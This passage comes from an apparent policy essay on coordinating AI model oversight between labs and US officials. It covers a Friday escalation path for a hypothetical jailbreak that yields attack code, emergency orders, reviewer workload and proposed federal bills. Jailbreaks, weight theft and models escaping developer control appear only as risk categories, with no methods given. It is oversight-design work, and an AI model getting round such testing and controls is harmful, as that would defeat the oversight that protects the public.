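Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three shared or which rule they broke. Both sides may be sincere. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator could easily think sharing a document is part of that job, while the security team thinks it isn't.

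What happened with METR, which is not a government body, could also happen to an engineer who answers a question from CAISI. Before testing starts, the lab should write down who may tell the testers what. Only the liaison or a deputy would make promises or give the lab's official position. Named engineers could answer technical questions on agreed subjects without asking permission each time, and would file a short note the same day. They would pass any other question to the liaison and would not be punished for having been asked.

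A lab could misuse such a rule to make sure officials hear only good news, so the rule needs an exception for any employee who believes the lab is hiding a serious danger. That employee should be able to contact a government office directly, without involving the liaison.

### A jailbreak late on a Friday

Suppose that at 5 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 7 May, three days after the launch, a researcher at another company tells CAISI about a jailbreak that makes the model write working attack code. The two sides could then follow an escalation path like this one.

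| Step | Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the evidence | Fri 7 p.m. | Whichever liaison heard first | Sends the other the exact prompts and answers, and says who else has them |
| Joint technical check | Sat 9 a.m. | The lab's safety staff and CAISI's testers | Repeat the jailbreak, try the same requests on other public models and search the logs for misuse |
| Narrow restriction | Sat noon | The lab | If the jailbreak works and matters, blocks that kind of request or turns off the affected feature for up to 72 hours |
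| Senior decision | Sun noon | The lab's chief executive and the Commerce Secretary, or their deputies | If the liaisons still disagree, hear both of them and the testers. The Secretary then decides whether to ask for more, or to order it |
| Written reasons | Sun 6 p.m. | The Commerce Secretary | States the evidence, the legal power (if any), what would end the restriction and when it expires |
| Appeal | Filed by Tue 11 May, answered by Fri 14 May | The lab, then a senior official who took no part in the decision | The lab presents its evidence, and the official upholds, narrows or ends the restriction |

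The path takes 43 hours from the first report to a senior decision. In June 2026 the order came about a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials, so this path is a little slower. Most of the extra time goes into the technical check. If officials had waited for a technical check in June, they would have learned that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The narrow restriction gives both sides time to decide carefully. A hastily built block also stops harmless requests, so it will annoy some customers, but far fewer than a shutdown would. The lab can impose the restriction on Friday night if the evidence already looks bad.

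Written reasons help everyone who wasn't on the call. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the June order took two models offline "without any public explanation". The full reasons may have to stay secret, but the government could publish one paragraph on what it restricted and until when.

The Secretary must also tell the lab whether it is getting an order or a request. The lab can appeal either one on this path, unlike at the FDA, where the appeals procedure doesn't cover informal requests such as the one to Sarepta.

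### When a government may skip steps

Some emergencies can't wait until Sunday. Officials should be free to go straight to a restriction if:

- attackers are already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm
- someone is copying the model's weights
- the evidence comes from an intelligence source that they can't reveal even to the lab's cleared staff
- they suspect someone at the lab
- nobody at the lab has answered any of the three numbers within an hour

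Officials could call every case an emergency. The FRONTIER Act has a sensible answer to this. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary thinks there is no time for that, he or she would have to include a written explanation with the order and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards. Congress would receive both documents within three days.

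The bill is less good at correcting mistakes quickly. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to rule. If the bill had been law when Commerce acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, and the company had asked for a hearing that day, the ruling could have come as late as 12 July. Commerce lifted the last controls on 30 June. The developer could also ask for the order to be cancelled and get an answer within 14 days, but the Secretary who issued the order would make that decision. Courts could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary made the order final, and a provisional order can last 45 days.

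### How many reviews happen at once?

The timetable works only if the government has enough testers. Their average workload follows from a short formula:

reviews under way = releases per year × review length in years

Five labs that each make six releases a year make 30 in total. With 30-day reviews, testers have about 2.5 reviews under way on an average day (30 × 30/365). With 90-day reviews, they have about 7.4 (30 × 90/365).

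The spacing of releases doesn't change these averages, but it strongly affects the peaks. Suppose all five labs release in the same week, once every two months. With 30-day reviews, the testers have five models to review for a month and then none for a month. With 90-day reviews, they haven't finished one batch when the next arrives, so they have ten models for about a month and five for the next. Even if labs released at random times, 30-day reviews would leave testers with five or more models on about one day in ten.

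Labs release models close together, partly because none wants a rival to have the newest model for long. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 22 September 2026. An estimate of six releases a year may also be too low, since Anthropic alone had four launches in the five months from 9 June to 9 November. Each change that requires new notice adds a smaller review.

A testing office staffed for the average would therefore fall behind when several labs were racing. It should probably be able to run five 30-day reviews at once, about twice the average, and have a few people available on Friday evenings. The notice on day −60 also helps, because the office can see a crowded month coming and borrow staff from other agencies, though the office must not tell one lab about another's dates.

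### What the federal proposals would fix

The FRONTIER Act would mostly improve what happens after something goes wrong. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, which would close the biggest gap in California's and New York's laws. The largest developers would also need regular assessments by independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

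The bill would do much less to give officials advance notice. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the same time as its release, so officials could first read about the model on launch day. The bill also makes its emergency orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but a future Secretary might get around this by citing a different reason. The June order, for example, cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models.

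The FRONTIER Act has been before two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation summed up its view of the bill in the title of a statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would mainly protect labs from orders like the one in June. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

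Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this requirement could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, though he likes the draft's rules on lab security and on models that escape containment.

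Hashim's main criticism seems right. A judge is a good check on a Secretary who acts on a weak report, but an emergency may not leave time to argue the case first. A short order followed within days by a court hearing would protect labs almost as well. The draft is also an odd change of position for Anthropic, which in June asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

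OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. It would also make CAISI a permanent, better-funded institution. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan examines the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her best point is that the deadline lets more models go out unreviewed when CAISI is overloaded, so the rule is weakest when several labs release at once. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Khan also notes that the blueprint's duty to report incidents lacks a clear threshold, a deadline and a named recipient. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled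 definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Money is also a constraint. Khan estimates that an earlier draft of the House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. Spread over 30 releases, that is about $3.3 million each if CAISI did nothing else. She expects experts' salaries and classified computing facilities to be harder to afford than the computing power for the tests.

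Under the disclosure plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported in October, officials might also learn about models that no release notice would cover, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

Research on information sharing, such as the 2025 proposal for an incident regime and the study of California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is more useful for the Friday path than for the release timetable, because much of it concerns what happens after an incident.

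Labs may also need to warn each other, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Competitors who share information can run into antitrust law, and a Senate bill from July would settle how that law applies to sharing information about frontier model risks, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Until Congress acts, CAISI could pass on a warning without naming the lab it came from.

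None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were near a deal on a separate bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to sources cited by Newsquawk. Labs and agencies can adopt most of the timetable without Congress, though an agreement between them can't remove the government's existing legal powers.

### Leaks, delay and small developers

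A rival or an investor could profit from the first notice, which gives the launch date two months ahead, and a leak becomes more likely as more offices receive it. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports to staff who need them, but it would also let every state's attorney general ask for copies. For a release, the first notice should go only to the named liaisons and contain no technical details that would help an attacker. Testers can often use the model on the lab's own servers, so the lab doesn't have to share the weights. If the date leaks anyway, a log of who opened the notice narrows the list of possible sources.

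Delay is a more serious objection. The law firm Haug Partners points out in *AI Regulation in Development* that 30 days may be both too long for a lab in a race and too short for proper testing. But the plan's first 17 days would cause almost no delay, because the lab would still be finishing the model. The main delay comes after 22 March, and its length depends on how much of the 43 days until the public release the lab would have spent on its own tests and partner launch anyway.

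If the testers are late, the lab should be able to go ahead unless the testers ask in writing for one extension of up to seven days and say what they still need to check. The 13 days with trusted partners could absorb the extension without moving the public launch. A lab that knows the longest possible delay can plan for it, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-5.6.

Small developers may not have three people for an on-call rota, and most don't need one. Anthropic praised California's SB 53 partly because it spares startups and smaller companies that are unlikely to build powerful models. The FRONTIER Act's provision on named contacts likewise covers only companies that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

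A small company may one day build a very capable model cheaply, and a spending threshold for advance notice would miss it. A threshold based on what the model can do would work better. A company whose model meets it for the first time could start with one liaison, one deputy and a two-page notice, while CAISI supplies the testers and the secure line. That would take the company a few days of work, and officials would not have to learn about the model from its customers.
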